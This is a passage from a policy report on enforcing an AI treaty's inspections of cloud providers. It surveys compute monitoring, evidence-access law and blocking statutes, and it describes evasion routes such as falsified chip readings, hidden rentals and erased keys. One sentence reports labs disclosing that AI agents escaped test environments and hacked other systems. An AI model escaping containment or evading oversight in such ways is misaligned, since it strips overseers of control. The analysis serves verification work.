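All of this assumes that P is honest, but P may have strong reasons to protect L. Google DeepMind's provider is its own parent company. Heim and colleagues also listed partnerships, as of 2024, between OpenAI and Microsoft, and between Anthropic and both Amazon and Google. They argued that a lab should not escape the rules by treating its computing as an internal matter. A provider can also depend on a lab without shared ownership. Nscale, for example, would risk a $45 billion contract if it reported Anthropic.

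A dishonest provider could leave a rental out of its records or put it under another customer's name. It could also replace a chip's readings with ones saved from a permitted job. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method works against such a provider only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering and signs them. Better software would not help, because the classifier's input would be false.

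The RAND paper offers a way to rely less on the provider. It describes six kinds of evidence, which it calls layers:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network cables between machines
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

Each layer, once fully developed, should be able to verify compliance largely on its own, so a government that wanted to cheat would have to defeat several at once.

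The taps and sensors deal most directly with a dishonest provider, because the inspecting state would not have to take P's word for what the devices recorded. Both sides would have reason to distrust the devices, since a tap could also be used for spying. The paper therefore suggests that the two sides agree on a simple, public design. The inspected side could take apart a random sample of the devices and limit how much data they send out. The inspectors could seal the devices and check some of the seals later. A small, separate computing center would analyze the recordings. Inspectors would supply and run its chips, while the inspected side controlled what left the room.

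Inspectors could use power sensors to compare the electricity the chips drew with what L's declared jobs should have needed. They could also use taps to check whether the data passing between machines matched those jobs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a group of machines, without any processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors could later use the fingerprints to test L's account of what the machines did, but they would still have to decide whether the agreement allowed that work.

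Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Manufacturers would have to redesign some of the hardware around the chips to tap every connection between them. Amodo's pilot covers one rack, while L's chips fill 2,500 servers. The RAND paper also covers only work that occupies thousands of chips for months, so it leaves out L's experiment, which used enough chips but lasted only six hours.

Whistleblowing and interviews need much less preparation. P's technicians might know about a rental that P left out of its records, but they probably would not know its purpose.

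Inspectors could also compare P's records with those of companies that have less to gain from helping L, such as the power company. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, L's six-hour experiment used about 72 megawatt-hours of electricity. If the chips would otherwise have been idle, the power company's meter would show a clear rise for those six hours, even if P had deleted its record of the rental. The meter might show almost no change if the chips would otherwise have been busy with customers' requests.

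## How could a cloud provider be compelled to cooperate?

Inspectors may learn from a power meter that P's records are false, but they still need P to produce the true ones and let them into the hall. The treaty itself doesn't require P to do either, because it binds only the states that sign it. Each state therefore has to pass its own law requiring P to cooperate.

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes this step compulsory. *Article VII National Implementation Measures*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each member to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal law. Each member must also apply that criminal law to its citizens abroad, but this duty covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings. If an AI agreement copied that wording, State A would have to be able to prosecute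 one of L's engineers for a forbidden experiment in State B, but it would have no duty to apply its criminal law to L or P for what they did there.

Many states have been slow to pass such laws. Twenty-eight years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, 166 of its 193 members had reported having one, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025). Only 130 of those laws covered all the initial measures expected of members. The remaining 27 members had either passed no law or sent no information. An AI agreement could start with far fewer states, but one host state without a law could leave a whole cloud region out of reach.

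### How US law opens a private chemical plant

The United States passed its law for the convention in 1998. The procedure is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, and it works like this:

1. The government asks the owner or the operator, occupant or agent in charge of the site for consent. That person may refuse for any reason or for none.
2. If the inspection is routine, the government then asks a judge for an administrative warrant. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing. It must show, among other things, that the site has a duty to report under the law and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure.
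3. If another state has demanded a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause and describe the place and the things to be searched, which can include data and computers.
4. Anyone who willfully obstructs an authorized inspection breaks the law.

The judge normally hears only the government, so a company cannot delay the warrant by arguing against it.

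A similar law could work quite well for routine visits to a data center, because a judge would only have to check that P's hall was on the list and that its turn had come. Challenge inspections would be harder, because nearly all the work chips do is legal, so finding eight thousand of them busy would probably not establish probable cause. A job in P's records that matched no registered experiment would be better evidence, but inspectors would need to see those records before they could get the warrant.

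The law is also written for premises with one person in charge. In a rented hall, that could be the landlord, P, or L, so an AI law would have to specify which company is responsible for each kind of evidence. It would also have to require P's staff to search P's systems on the inspectors' behalf.

The penalties suit a chemical plant better than a cloud company. Refusing entry carries a fine of up to $25,000 a day, and a person who knowingly refuses can go to prison for up to a year, according to the eCFR's *Violations of the Act subject to administrative and criminal enforcement proceedings*. An inflation adjustment has raised the maximum fine to $48,119, according to another part of the eCFR. Anthropic's contract at the Monarch campus brings Nscale about $20 million a day. The fine would do little to deter a provider with that much revenue, though the prison term might deter its managers.

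The basic maximum penalty for withholding a required record is $5,000, much less than the penalty for refusing entry. For AI research, withholding records should carry the larger penalty, because inspectors would learn more from P's usage records than from walking through the hall.

Other parts of the law would be awkward in an AI agreement. It excludes research data from inspections unless the convention requires it, but AI inspectors would most want to see research data. It also bars sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories, which for AI might mean that foreign inspectors had to examine logs and checkpoints inside the country. The president may also refuse any inspection that he decides could threaten national security. A president could easily make that claim about inspecting a frontier lab, and China would presumably want the same right to refuse.

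### Putting cloud providers under direct oversight

European financial regulators already have powers over cloud companies much like the powers AI inspectors would need. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep banks and insurers working when their technology fails. It lets the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly, even though the supplier is not a financial company.

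EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains how the authorities chose the first group of critical providers. Banks and other financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. The authorities collected these registers, worked out which suppliers mattered most and would be hardest to replace, and gave each candidate a chance to object.

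ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025), published on November 18, contains 19 providers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It also includes Equinix and InterXion, which rent out space and power in data centers, so the oversight covers some landlords and operators as well as cloud providers. Nscale and SpaceX are not on the list. Both supply huge amounts of computing to Anthropic, but DORA designates suppliers by their importance to the financial sector.

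An AI law could use the same method with a different measure. Each declared lab would file a register of its computing contracts, and regulators would designate any provider that supplied more than a set number of H100-equivalents. Regulators would then learn about small or new providers from the labs that use them. They would have to update the list more often than the EU, which updates its own once a year.

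Under the European Union's *Article 39 Inspections* (2022), officials may enter any business premises of a designated provider and seal rooms, books or records for as long as the inspection requires. They must normally give reasonable notice, but can skip it if a warning would make the inspection useless. This exception would be important for Lab L, which could empty its storage before the inspectors arrived if it were warned.

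DORA inspectors may examine only systems and data that are used for services to financial firms or contribute to those services. In State B, an inspector could examine P's login system if banks relied on it too, but would have little reason to look at 8,000 chips that only L used. The overseer must also try to limit disruption to customers outside finance, such as L. An AI law could keep the right of entry almost unchanged, but it would need to redefine what inspectors may examine.

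The European Union's *Article 35 Powers of the Lead Overseer* (2022) requires the overseer to impose a daily penalty on a provider that refuses information, inspections or follow-up reports. The penalty can begin only after the provider has had at least 30 days to comply. It can reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover and lasts for at most six months, so the total can't exceed about 1.8 days' turnover. If P's turnover were $100 billion a year, that would be roughly $500 million, which P might pay to keep a contract worth tens of billions. The penalty applies only to these refusals, so a provider that rejects the overseer's recommendations faces no such fine, though the overseer may publish the fact.

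Under DORA, national regulators may tell banks to end their contracts with a provider that resists an inspection. For Amazon or Microsoft, losing Europe's banks would be far worse than the fine. This threat would not work on a provider whose only large customer was an AI lab, so an AI law would have to target the lab.

A fine is also hard to collect from a company with no property in the country. DORA therefore requires a designated foreign provider to set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months if it wants to keep serving financial firms there. According to the law's introduction, this is because other countries had no comparable system through which EU supervisors could get the same result.

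But a local subsidiary may control little of the business. For several American companies, the EU's list names a European subsidiary, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, while for others, including IBM, it names the parent. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported concern that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. If State B designated P's local subsidiary, the subsidiary could open the hall, but the usage records might be on a system that only P's head office in State A could search. A separate provision of DORA, Article 36, covers premises outside the EU.

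The UK Treasury has similarly designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical suppliers to finance, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. The legal names in Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* show that the Amazon, Google and Microsoft subsidiaries are the same ones the EU chose. These subsidiaries, including an Irish one, now answer to regulators in both places. European and British authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on this oversight.

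AI labs may come under DORA themselves. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reported that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026 expected specialist AI developers to meet the criteria in future, though they set no timetable. One of them, Marc Andries, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining. A company can apply for designation for a fee of €50,000 and should get an answer within six months, according to the EBA's *DORA oversight* page. The companies' interest suggests that large suppliers don't necessarily fear direct oversight, perhaps because one regulator is easier to deal with than hundreds of banks that each want an audit. It is weaker evidence of how they would receive inspectors from a rival state.

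### Writing access into the contract

DORA also influences cloud providers through their customers. A bank that rents cloud services must have a written contract that includes certain terms, whether or not regulators have designated the provider. The European Union's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022) lists these terms, and the table adapts the most relevant ones to Lab L's contract with P.

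| What a bank's contract must contain | The same term for Lab L | What would need to change |
|---|---|---|
| The regions or countries where the supplier works and stores data | L's jobs run in State B, with copies in State C | Name the buildings, since a region may have five |
| Advance notice before those locations change | P warns L before it moves the work | Send the notice to inspectors too |
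| Full cooperation with the bank's regulators | P cooperates with L's regulator | Include foreign inspectors |
| Access, inspection and audit rights, for important services | Inspectors may enter the hall and copy P's documents | Cover usage records explicitly |
| Another form of assurance where other customers' rights are at stake | P proves a fact about the hall without exposing its other tenants | Agree in advance what proof is enough |

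The access rights in the fourth row are "unrestricted", and the provider may not use its other contracts or internal policies to limit them. P could not refuse an inspector entry by citing its agreement with the landlord or its promises to another customer. Under the fifth row, however, if opening a hall would expose a hospital's data, P and L could agree on other evidence, such as an independent auditor's count of the chips.

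A regulator can use a lab's contracts to put pressure on providers it has no authority over. Suppose P were a State D company and State D had not joined the agreement. State A could not give P orders, but it could forbid L to rent from any provider that refused these terms. P would then have to accept inspectors or lose L as a customer. The pressure is greatest on providers that depend on one lab, which DORA's threat of lost bank customers would not affect.

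A bank has reason to use such rights fully, because it wants to know whether its supplier is reliable. L, however, might be happy for P's records to stay closed. The contract would therefore have to give the regulator a right that it could enforce without L's help and that L could not waive. L would also have to ensure that P put the same terms into its contracts with the landlord, the operator and the owner of the chips. Otherwise, inspectors might not learn until they reached the site that one of these parties had refused the terms.

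### Conditions on chips and models

A state that controls the supply of AI chips can demand access as a condition of sale. In October 2024 the US Commerce Department opened its validated-end-user program to foreign data centers. A data center that passes a security review can receive advanced chips without a separate license for each shipment. The applicant must describe its customers and security and agree to let American officials check its compliance on site. This is the closest current equivalent to a right to inspect foreign AI data centers, and it depends on the owner wanting to buy more chips.

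The program's future became uncertain in 2025. A much wider chip rule rewrote it in January, and in May the department announced that it would rescind that rule and not enforce it. The department has since attached conditions to particular deals. In November it let G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements.

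Export conditions apply to a provider of any nationality, but they are strongest before delivery. Once P has its 20,000 chips, State A can still threaten to withhold the next generation or spare parts, which would worry a growing company more than one that had finished building. The conditions are also one-sided, because American officials visit to check that chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer, and China could not use these visits to see what an American lab was doing. China would also be unlikely to treat American inspectors in a third country as neutral. An agreement could solve this if the license required the provider to admit a joint team.

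On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare. The order shows that a government can act quickly against a domestic company when it already has the legal power. But stopping a service is simpler than examining one, and an order to withdraw a model gives inspectors no records of how the lab made it.

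### Knowing who the customer is

Other proposals would make providers collect the information inspectors need. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when the executive order behind the AI reporting requirement ended a year later.

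Congress has worked on a related problem, which is that customers barred from buying certain chips can still rent them. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to people who use controlled chips over the internet from abroad, and sent it to the Senate. The November 2026 licensing rule already covers much of the same activity, and it gives cloud providers a strong reason to find out who owns the companies that rent from them.

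These measures could have exposed the Chinese developer behind the Malaysian company if the data center's operator had asked who owned the tenant and received an honest answer. They would not expose Lab L, because the American proposals target foreign customers and L is a State A company renting from another State A company. An agreement that checks every side's labs would have to require P to identify and report its domestic customers too.

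### The EU's powers over AI companies

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and restrict their sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit equals about 11 days' turnover, which is six times the maximum under DORA.

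The Commission's powers under the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models are directed at the developer, L, and renting out machines does not make the cloud provider, P, a developer. The Commission could ask L for its bills from P, but those articles focus on documents and access to the model. Unlike DORA, they include no right to enter a provider's data hall and seal it.

The first real test may come soon. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly within the month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests in which the agents escaped.

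Automated research would raise the same dispute. L's agent probably runs on a model that L already sells, and the Commission could argue that the act covers that model wherever L uses it. L could reply that the overnight experiment in State B was exempt because the new model the agent trained there has no customers yet. If L's view won, the act would cover the agent but not its experiments. An agreement on automated research could not keep this exemption, because the exemption would exclude most of what inspectors were there to check.

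### How far a provider's nationality reaches

Most of these laws depend on where a company does business. A state can also claim authority over its own companies, even for what they do abroad. Lawyers call a basis for claiming authority a jurisdictional hook. Because P is a State A company, State A has such a hook and could order P's head office to hand over the records of P's cloud region in State B.

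In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often governments have this hook. They searched public sources and found 775 data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. For each project, they looked for the operator, defined as the company that ran the data center or provided its cloud services.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
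|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run a minority of the projects, but their projects tend to be more expensive. Richardson and colleagues combined this with an outside estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies run 48% of the rest, the US government has some claim over 54% + (46% × 48%), or about 76% of the total.

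The 76% figure is a rough estimate. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024, before OpenAI and its partners announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The calculation uses investment as a measure of computing power, although land costs, labor costs and bulk discounts vary from place to place, and it includes unbuilt projects. The largest uncertainty comes from projects whose operators are unknown. If none of those operators were American, the US share of investment in the sample would be 48%, and if all of them were, it would be 84%. China also publishes little about its data centers, so the sample probably overstates the American share worldwide.

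Even allowing for wide margins of error, American companies were the only identified operators, by investment, in far more countries than Chinese companies were (26 versus 8). Under a rule that each government must make its own companies cooperate everywhere, the United States would therefore have to produce far more foreign records than China would. The United States might object to the burden, and China might object that so much of the evidence would reach inspectors through the United States.

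A legal claim also gives a government far less than control. Richardson and colleagues note that the result of a claim depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing agreements between states, and they expect the United States to negotiate such claims with the host countries. Two governments can have claims on the same hall, as Britain and the United States do at the Monarch campus.

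### What each lever could get from P

On the morning after L's experiment, inspectors would want several different things from P, and no single law would deliver them all.

| What inspectors want | Most promising lever | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| P's usage records for that night | An order from State A to its own company | A blocking law in State B might forbid P to obey |
| Entry to the hall | A State B law with warrants, like the American one for chemical plants | State B has to have passed it |
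| A list of the buildings L uses | Terms in L's contract, plus a register that L files | L may leave out a rental in another name |
| The owner behind an unfamiliar tenant | Customer-identification rules | The customer may lie, and current proposals cover only foreigners |
| Cooperation from a provider that keeps refusing | A ban on renting to declared labs, or on buying new chips | The government must be willing to hurt its own industry |

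The ban on renting looks like the best sanction because it costs P the whole contract with L instead of two days' turnover, and State A can apply it to a provider from any country by giving L an order. But if L depended on P for most of its chips, a sudden ban would stop L's permitted work and cut off its customers, so State A would hesitate to use it. Smaller steps, such as barring new rentals first, would be easier to carry out, so P would be more likely to believe the threat.

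All this assumes that State A wants the truth about L. A government that was helping its own lab cheat could delay the warrant application, or tell P privately that it would not collect the fine. State B would then be best placed to compel P, because P has a data hall there that it cannot move and a business there that it wants to keep. The agreement should therefore require host states to pass their own laws, with penalties they can impose without waiting for State A to act.

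The order in which governments use these powers also matters, because L can erase a key in under a second. DORA allows a provider 30 days before the first fine, and even a prompt judge may need a day to issue a warrant. P should therefore have a standing duty to keep its usage records for the 12-month look-back period, and inspectors should first send a preservation order, a binding instruction to leave the data unchanged, which takes effect before anyone argues about access.

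## What happens when the data is in a country that forbids handing it over?

Suppose P keeps the usage records for L's experiment on servers in State B, and State A orders P's head office to hand them over. State B has a blocking law, which forbids people and companies from complying with a foreign authority's demand. P must then break the law of one country or the other. A preservation order may keep the records intact, but the inspectors still can't read them.

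Companies have already faced this choice over staff emails, source code and customers' messages. When governments want data, they have tended to argue that the company's control of it matters more than its location, and to argue the reverse when another government wants it.

### The mailboxes in China

The clearest example is Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. The European Commission suspected that Chinese subsidies gave it an unfair advantage in Europe and investigated it under the EU's 2022 Foreign Subsidies Regulation. From April 23 to 26, 2024, inspectors searched the offices of its subsidiaries in Poland and the Netherlands and asked for the mailboxes of several employees, all Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China, according to the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands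 v Commission* (2024).

The Commission told the subsidiaries to keep the mailboxes unchanged and hand them over by May 27. A company that obstructs such an inspection can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*. That daily rate is five times the maximum under DORA.

Nuctech said obeying would break Chinese law. China requires official approval before anyone gives a foreign authority data stored in the country, and disclosing state secrets without approval is punishable by up to seven years in prison. On May 29 the subsidiaries asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it until the court ruled.

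To win a suspension, they had to show that their case had some apparent merit, that they would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and that their interests outweighed the public's. On August 12, 2024, the court's president found that they had shown none of these.

On the merits, he reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information from abroad when a company's conduct has substantial effects in the EU, because otherwise companies would store their data elsewhere to obstruct investigations. The subsidiaries had not explained why they couldn't open the mailboxes from their own laptops, or how Chinese law could stop a European company from answering.

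The claim of irreparable harm failed for lack of evidence. The Chinese laws that Nuctech cited forbade disclosure without approval, but the subsidiaries had not shown that anyone had asked for approval or that any mailbox contained state secrets. They could also recover the cost of any Chinese fines later. On the balance of interests, the president wrote that companies were "at liberty to choose the location where they store their information" but could not use that freedom to deny the Commission access to work emails.

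Nuctech appealed, and lost again on March 21, 2025. The vice-president of the Court of Justice, the higher court, considered only harm. Nuctech had warned that China might suspend its business or revoke its licenses, which would be worse than a fine, but it had not given enough evidence that this would cause irreparable damage. Since failing one of the three conditions was enough to lose, the vice-president did not consider whether the Commission had the power to demand the data.

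| Question | August 2024 | March 2025 | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the Commission stop while the case continues? | No | No | Decided |
| May it demand data from servers in China? | Nuctech had no apparent case against it | Not considered | Undecided |
| Did Chinese law make it impossible to comply? | Nuctech had not shown this | Nuctech had not shown this | Undecided |
| Would a formal Chinese ban make a difference? | There was no ban yet | There was no ban yet | Undecided |

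In the first ruling, the president expressly left it to the judges in the main case to decide whether the EU may demand whatever the computers in a company's European offices can open. Some commentary, such as Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China’s Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules* (2026), nonetheless treats the ruling as a final decision that it may.

Those judges held a hearing on April 14, 2026. According to Nuctech's lawyers in VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), the dispute concerns 21 mailboxes that the company had archived in China before it had any reason to expect an investigation. The regulation lets inspectors demand information that is "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", and the judges must decide whether an archive on a parent company's server qualifies. *EU court questions Nuctech’s ‘accessibility’ of Chinese information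 in FSR raid* (Crofts, 2026) reports that Nuctech said officials had forced it to hand over digital information "under duress". The judges asked whether the company's IT arrangements might undermine enforcement.

The judges may never rule on the larger question of data held in China. According to *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026), the court also explored whether Nuctech could challenge the follow-up demands for the mailboxes at all. The president had noted in 2024 that the inspection decision's legality depended on what the Commission knew when adopting it, and the inspectors asked for the emails only later. The court could therefore uphold the decision without settling that question. It had not ruled by June 15, when Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026) reviewed the case, and there has been no news of a judgment since.

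Whatever the judges decide, a company could get around a rule based on access by cutting off its European staff from the servers in China. It could then say truthfully that those staff can't open the files. Skadden's *EU Court Upholds Commission’s Power To Demand Data Held by Foreign Companies* (2024) lists this kind of separation among the issues the ruling raises. Lab L could do the same to any office that inspectors were likely to visit. A test based on L's authority over the data would be harder to escape, because L would have to give up that authority.

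### China forbids anyone to help

On May 15, 2026, a month after the hearing, China's Ministry of Justice declared the EU's cross-border demands in the Nuctech case improper. It barred any organization or individual from carrying them out or assisting with them. This was the first use of a regulation China adopted in April.

The ministry objected that the EU had demanded broad and unnecessary information from inside China. Squire Patton Boggs (2026) reads the order as letting the Commission ask the European subsidiaries for their own data, but not for the data of Nuctech's Chinese companies, its suppliers or its banks. The 21 mailboxes are hard to classify because people working in Europe used them, but the servers are in China.

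The same law firm argues that the order mainly targets third parties whose help the Commission needs, including banks, lawyers and IT companies. If they ignore it, China can issue an order against them by name. Disobeying that second order can lead to fines, trade restrictions and limits on travel to China. Chinese companies that suffer losses can also sue.

Mei (2026), in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*, considers enforcement against European companies with no assets in China largely symbolic. But a third-party cloud provider with a data hall in each of two rival countries has assets that both governments can reach, so it would have to take both governments' threats of enforcement seriously.

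The order also strengthens Nuctech's argument in court, because in 2024 the company could offer only its own account of what Chinese law forbade. An affected company may apply to the Chinese authorities for an exemption, but nobody yet knows how this works in practice. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* had already concluded from the 2024 ruling that companies in this position may need to ask China for permission or risk penalties in both places.

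If a company still refuses, the Commission can decide the case on the facts it has, which usually favors the Commission. In an investigation of Chinese coated paper around 2010, banks withheld records of their loans to paper producers. Geopolitechs reports that the Commission used interest rates from elsewhere instead and concluded that the loans were subsidies, and that the producers lost in court.

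China used the regulation again on August 19, over the EU's investigation of the online retailer JD.com, which wants to buy the German electronics chain Ceconomy. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson threatening countermeasures if the EU persists. The Commission had opened its in-depth investigation less than three months earlier, so a blocking order can arrive while inspectors are still collecting evidence.

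### The source code that could not leave

A private dispute between an American and a Chinese software company is closer to AI inspection, because the evidence was source code and the Chinese company offered to let reviewers examine it where it was kept. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reported the case on November 30, 2026. The article does not name the companies and relies largely on the winning side's lawyers, so the American company might describe the dispute differently.

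In May 2020 an American company that made software for automating repetitive office work accused a three-year-old Chinese rival of copying code and threatened to sue for $268 million. They settled on July 14. The Chinese company would send the source code of all its automation products electronically to an outside reviewer, up to once a year for three years, and the reviewer would look for copying. A single arbitrator in New York would decide any dispute.

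Forty-five days later, China added some AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, and the new restrictions covered the company's core product. The company applied for an export license in November, explained its case at a meeting with experts in December, and received a written refusal on January 4, 2021. It then proposed that the American company and the reviewer examine the code in China.

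The arbitrator rejected this offer. The American company had argued that its rival was using the license application to create an obstacle, and that a code review for an arbitration needed no export approval. In May 2023 the arbitrator awarded the American company $70 million, with interest at 9% a year.

Under the New York Convention, a treaty with more than 170 members, courts normally enforce commercial arbitration awards made in other member countries. The American company asked a Chinese court to enforce its award in January 2025. At the first hearing, it dropped its demand for the code and asked only for the money. On October 15, 2026, after judges at two higher levels had reviewed the case, the court refused under an exception for awards that violate a country's public policy. In its view, the arbitrator had in effect overruled Chinese regulators, knowing that they had refused the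 license.

The Chinese company's offer distinguishes moving evidence to the inspectors, which the export ban prevented, from moving the inspectors to the evidence, which the company believed Chinese law allowed. Nuctech's case did not separate the two. If the agreement on code review had provided for both from the start, the license refusal might have changed only where the review took place.

A reviewer looking for copied code needs both programs. When the arbitrator rejected the offer, a protective order also barred anyone from moving the American company's code to China. Since the Chinese code could not leave China, no reviewer could lawfully compare the two anywhere.

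AI inspectors could face the same deadlock. To check Lab L's experiment, they would need to compare L's logs in State A with P's usage records in State B. If each state let inspectors read the records held there but let no information leave, two teams could each examine half the evidence and never find a mismatch. Some information has to cross the border, even if it is only a list of job times and chip counts.

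### From the server's location to the provider's control

American courts first tried to settle such disputes by location. In December 2013, as part of a drug investigation, a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's email account. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin because it stored messages near the country that a customer gave when signing up. Its American staff could have retrieved them from the United States, but Microsoft refused to hand them over. In July 2016 a federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft, holding that the 1986 law behind the warrant did not apply abroad and that any invasion of the customer's privacy would take place in Ireland.

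This reasoning was difficult to apply to Google, whose software moved data between countries automatically and sometimes split a file among several of them. A file could change countries after a judge signed a warrant and before Google looked for it. In February 2017 a magistrate judge in Philadelphia ordered Google to produce emails that it might have stored abroad. He reasoned that the customer could still use a file after Google copied it to California, so the search would take place in the United States when agents read the copy. He also noted that only Google's American staff could retrieve the data, so no foreign government could help obtain it. Other American judges reached similar conclusions that year.

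The Google ruling is especially relevant to frontier labs because their checkpoints can move between regions in the same way. If location decided who could demand a checkpoint, P's software could change who had that power by moving the checkpoint overnight, without anyone at L or P intending it.

In March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's case, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which replaced the location test. A provider subject to an American order must now preserve or hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case because nothing remained to decide.

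The control test works well for Lab L's storage in State C. If State A had such a law, it could order P to produce L's checkpoint from State C without knowing which building held it. But P controls only the encrypted file, and the act does not require providers to be able to decrypt what they store. State A would need to issue a second order to L, which holds the key.

The CLOUD Act serves criminal investigations. American investigators generally need probable cause to read stored files, and a routine inspection would have none. An AI agreement could copy the act's definition of what a provider must produce, but it would need different grounds for requiring providers to produce it.

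A control test also does not cancel another country's ban. In a case the US Supreme Court decided in 1987, people injured when a French-made aircraft crashed in Iowa had sued its manufacturer, Aérospatiale. French law forbade the company to send the documents they wanted. The court held that American judges could order disclosure despite such a law, but should weigh the foreign state's interests. Geopolitechs notes that judges have usually ordered disclosure. Aérospatiale could still be prosecuted in France.

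The United States also has a blocking law, a 1986 statute that generally forbids American providers to give foreign governments the contents of customers' messages. The CLOUD Act lifts that ban for countries that sign an agreement with the United States, and agreements with the UK and Australia are in force. British investigators can now send some orders directly to an American provider, which may answer without breaking American law.

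Agreements under the US CLOUD Act are the best existing model for how countries can agree to lift a blocking law, but they would need large changes to work for AI inspections. They cover only serious crime, and the United States signs them only with governments that it certifies as protecting privacy and civil liberties. China would be unlikely to qualify. Foreign governments also may not use the agreements to target Americans or American companies, so they could not use them to inspect any American lab.

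### Europe's restrictions and China's draft controls

The EU demanded Nuctech emails held in China, but it restricts similar foreign demands for data held in Europe. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an order from a foreign court or authority to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. A company may still have another lawful ground for sending the data, but it can't rely on the foreign order alone.

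Model parameters may contain little that counts as personal data, but job records can include engineers' logins, and agents' transcripts may include engineers' names. P could remove some of these details before sending a record abroad, but inspectors might need them. Since September 2025, a newer law, the Data Act, has applied a similar rule to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. If State B were an EU country, the two laws together could cover almost everything P stored there. Both laws accept an international agreement as a valid basis for a foreign demand, so an AI treaty would not have to override them.

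Inside the EU, governments have made such demands much faster. The e-Evidence Regulation, which took effect on August 18, 2026, lets authorities in one participating country send an order directly to a provider's representative in another. The provider has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days and can extend that by 30. When a provider only stores data for another company, the order should normally go to that company, unless this would harm the investigation.

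These rules apply wherever the data is stored, so a provider can't object merely because the data is outside the EU. It can object that a non-EU country's law forbids it to comply, and a court then weighs the conflict. Like the CLOUD Act, the regulation covers only criminal cases. But its eight-hour deadline is a useful precedent, because it shows that governments can require large providers to respond across a border within the 12 hours that Lab L had to empty its storage.

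China may soon restrict exports of some of the evidence that AI inspectors would want most. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

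If the draft becomes law in this form, a Chinese lab might need a license to send inspectors a checkpoint, but not to let them query the same model over the internet. Remote queries would help them test what a finished model can do, but inspectors would need the code, logs and transcripts to learn which experiments produced the model or how much of the research its agents had directed.

### A treaty clause that lifts the ban

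The most direct remedy is for the states in an AI agreement to promise that their blocking laws will not apply to its inspections. A clause might read:

> No party may forbid or punish the disclosure of evidence that this agreement requires, or allow anyone to sue over it. This applies to laws already in force and to laws passed later.

The second sentence is there because the law changed 45 days after the settlement in the source-code case. The words about lawsuits are there because China's new regulation lets companies claim damages from those who obey a foreign demand. "Forbid" would have to cover export controls, privacy laws and secrecy laws as well as orders like the one in the Nuctech case, because any of them could stop P from handing over a record.

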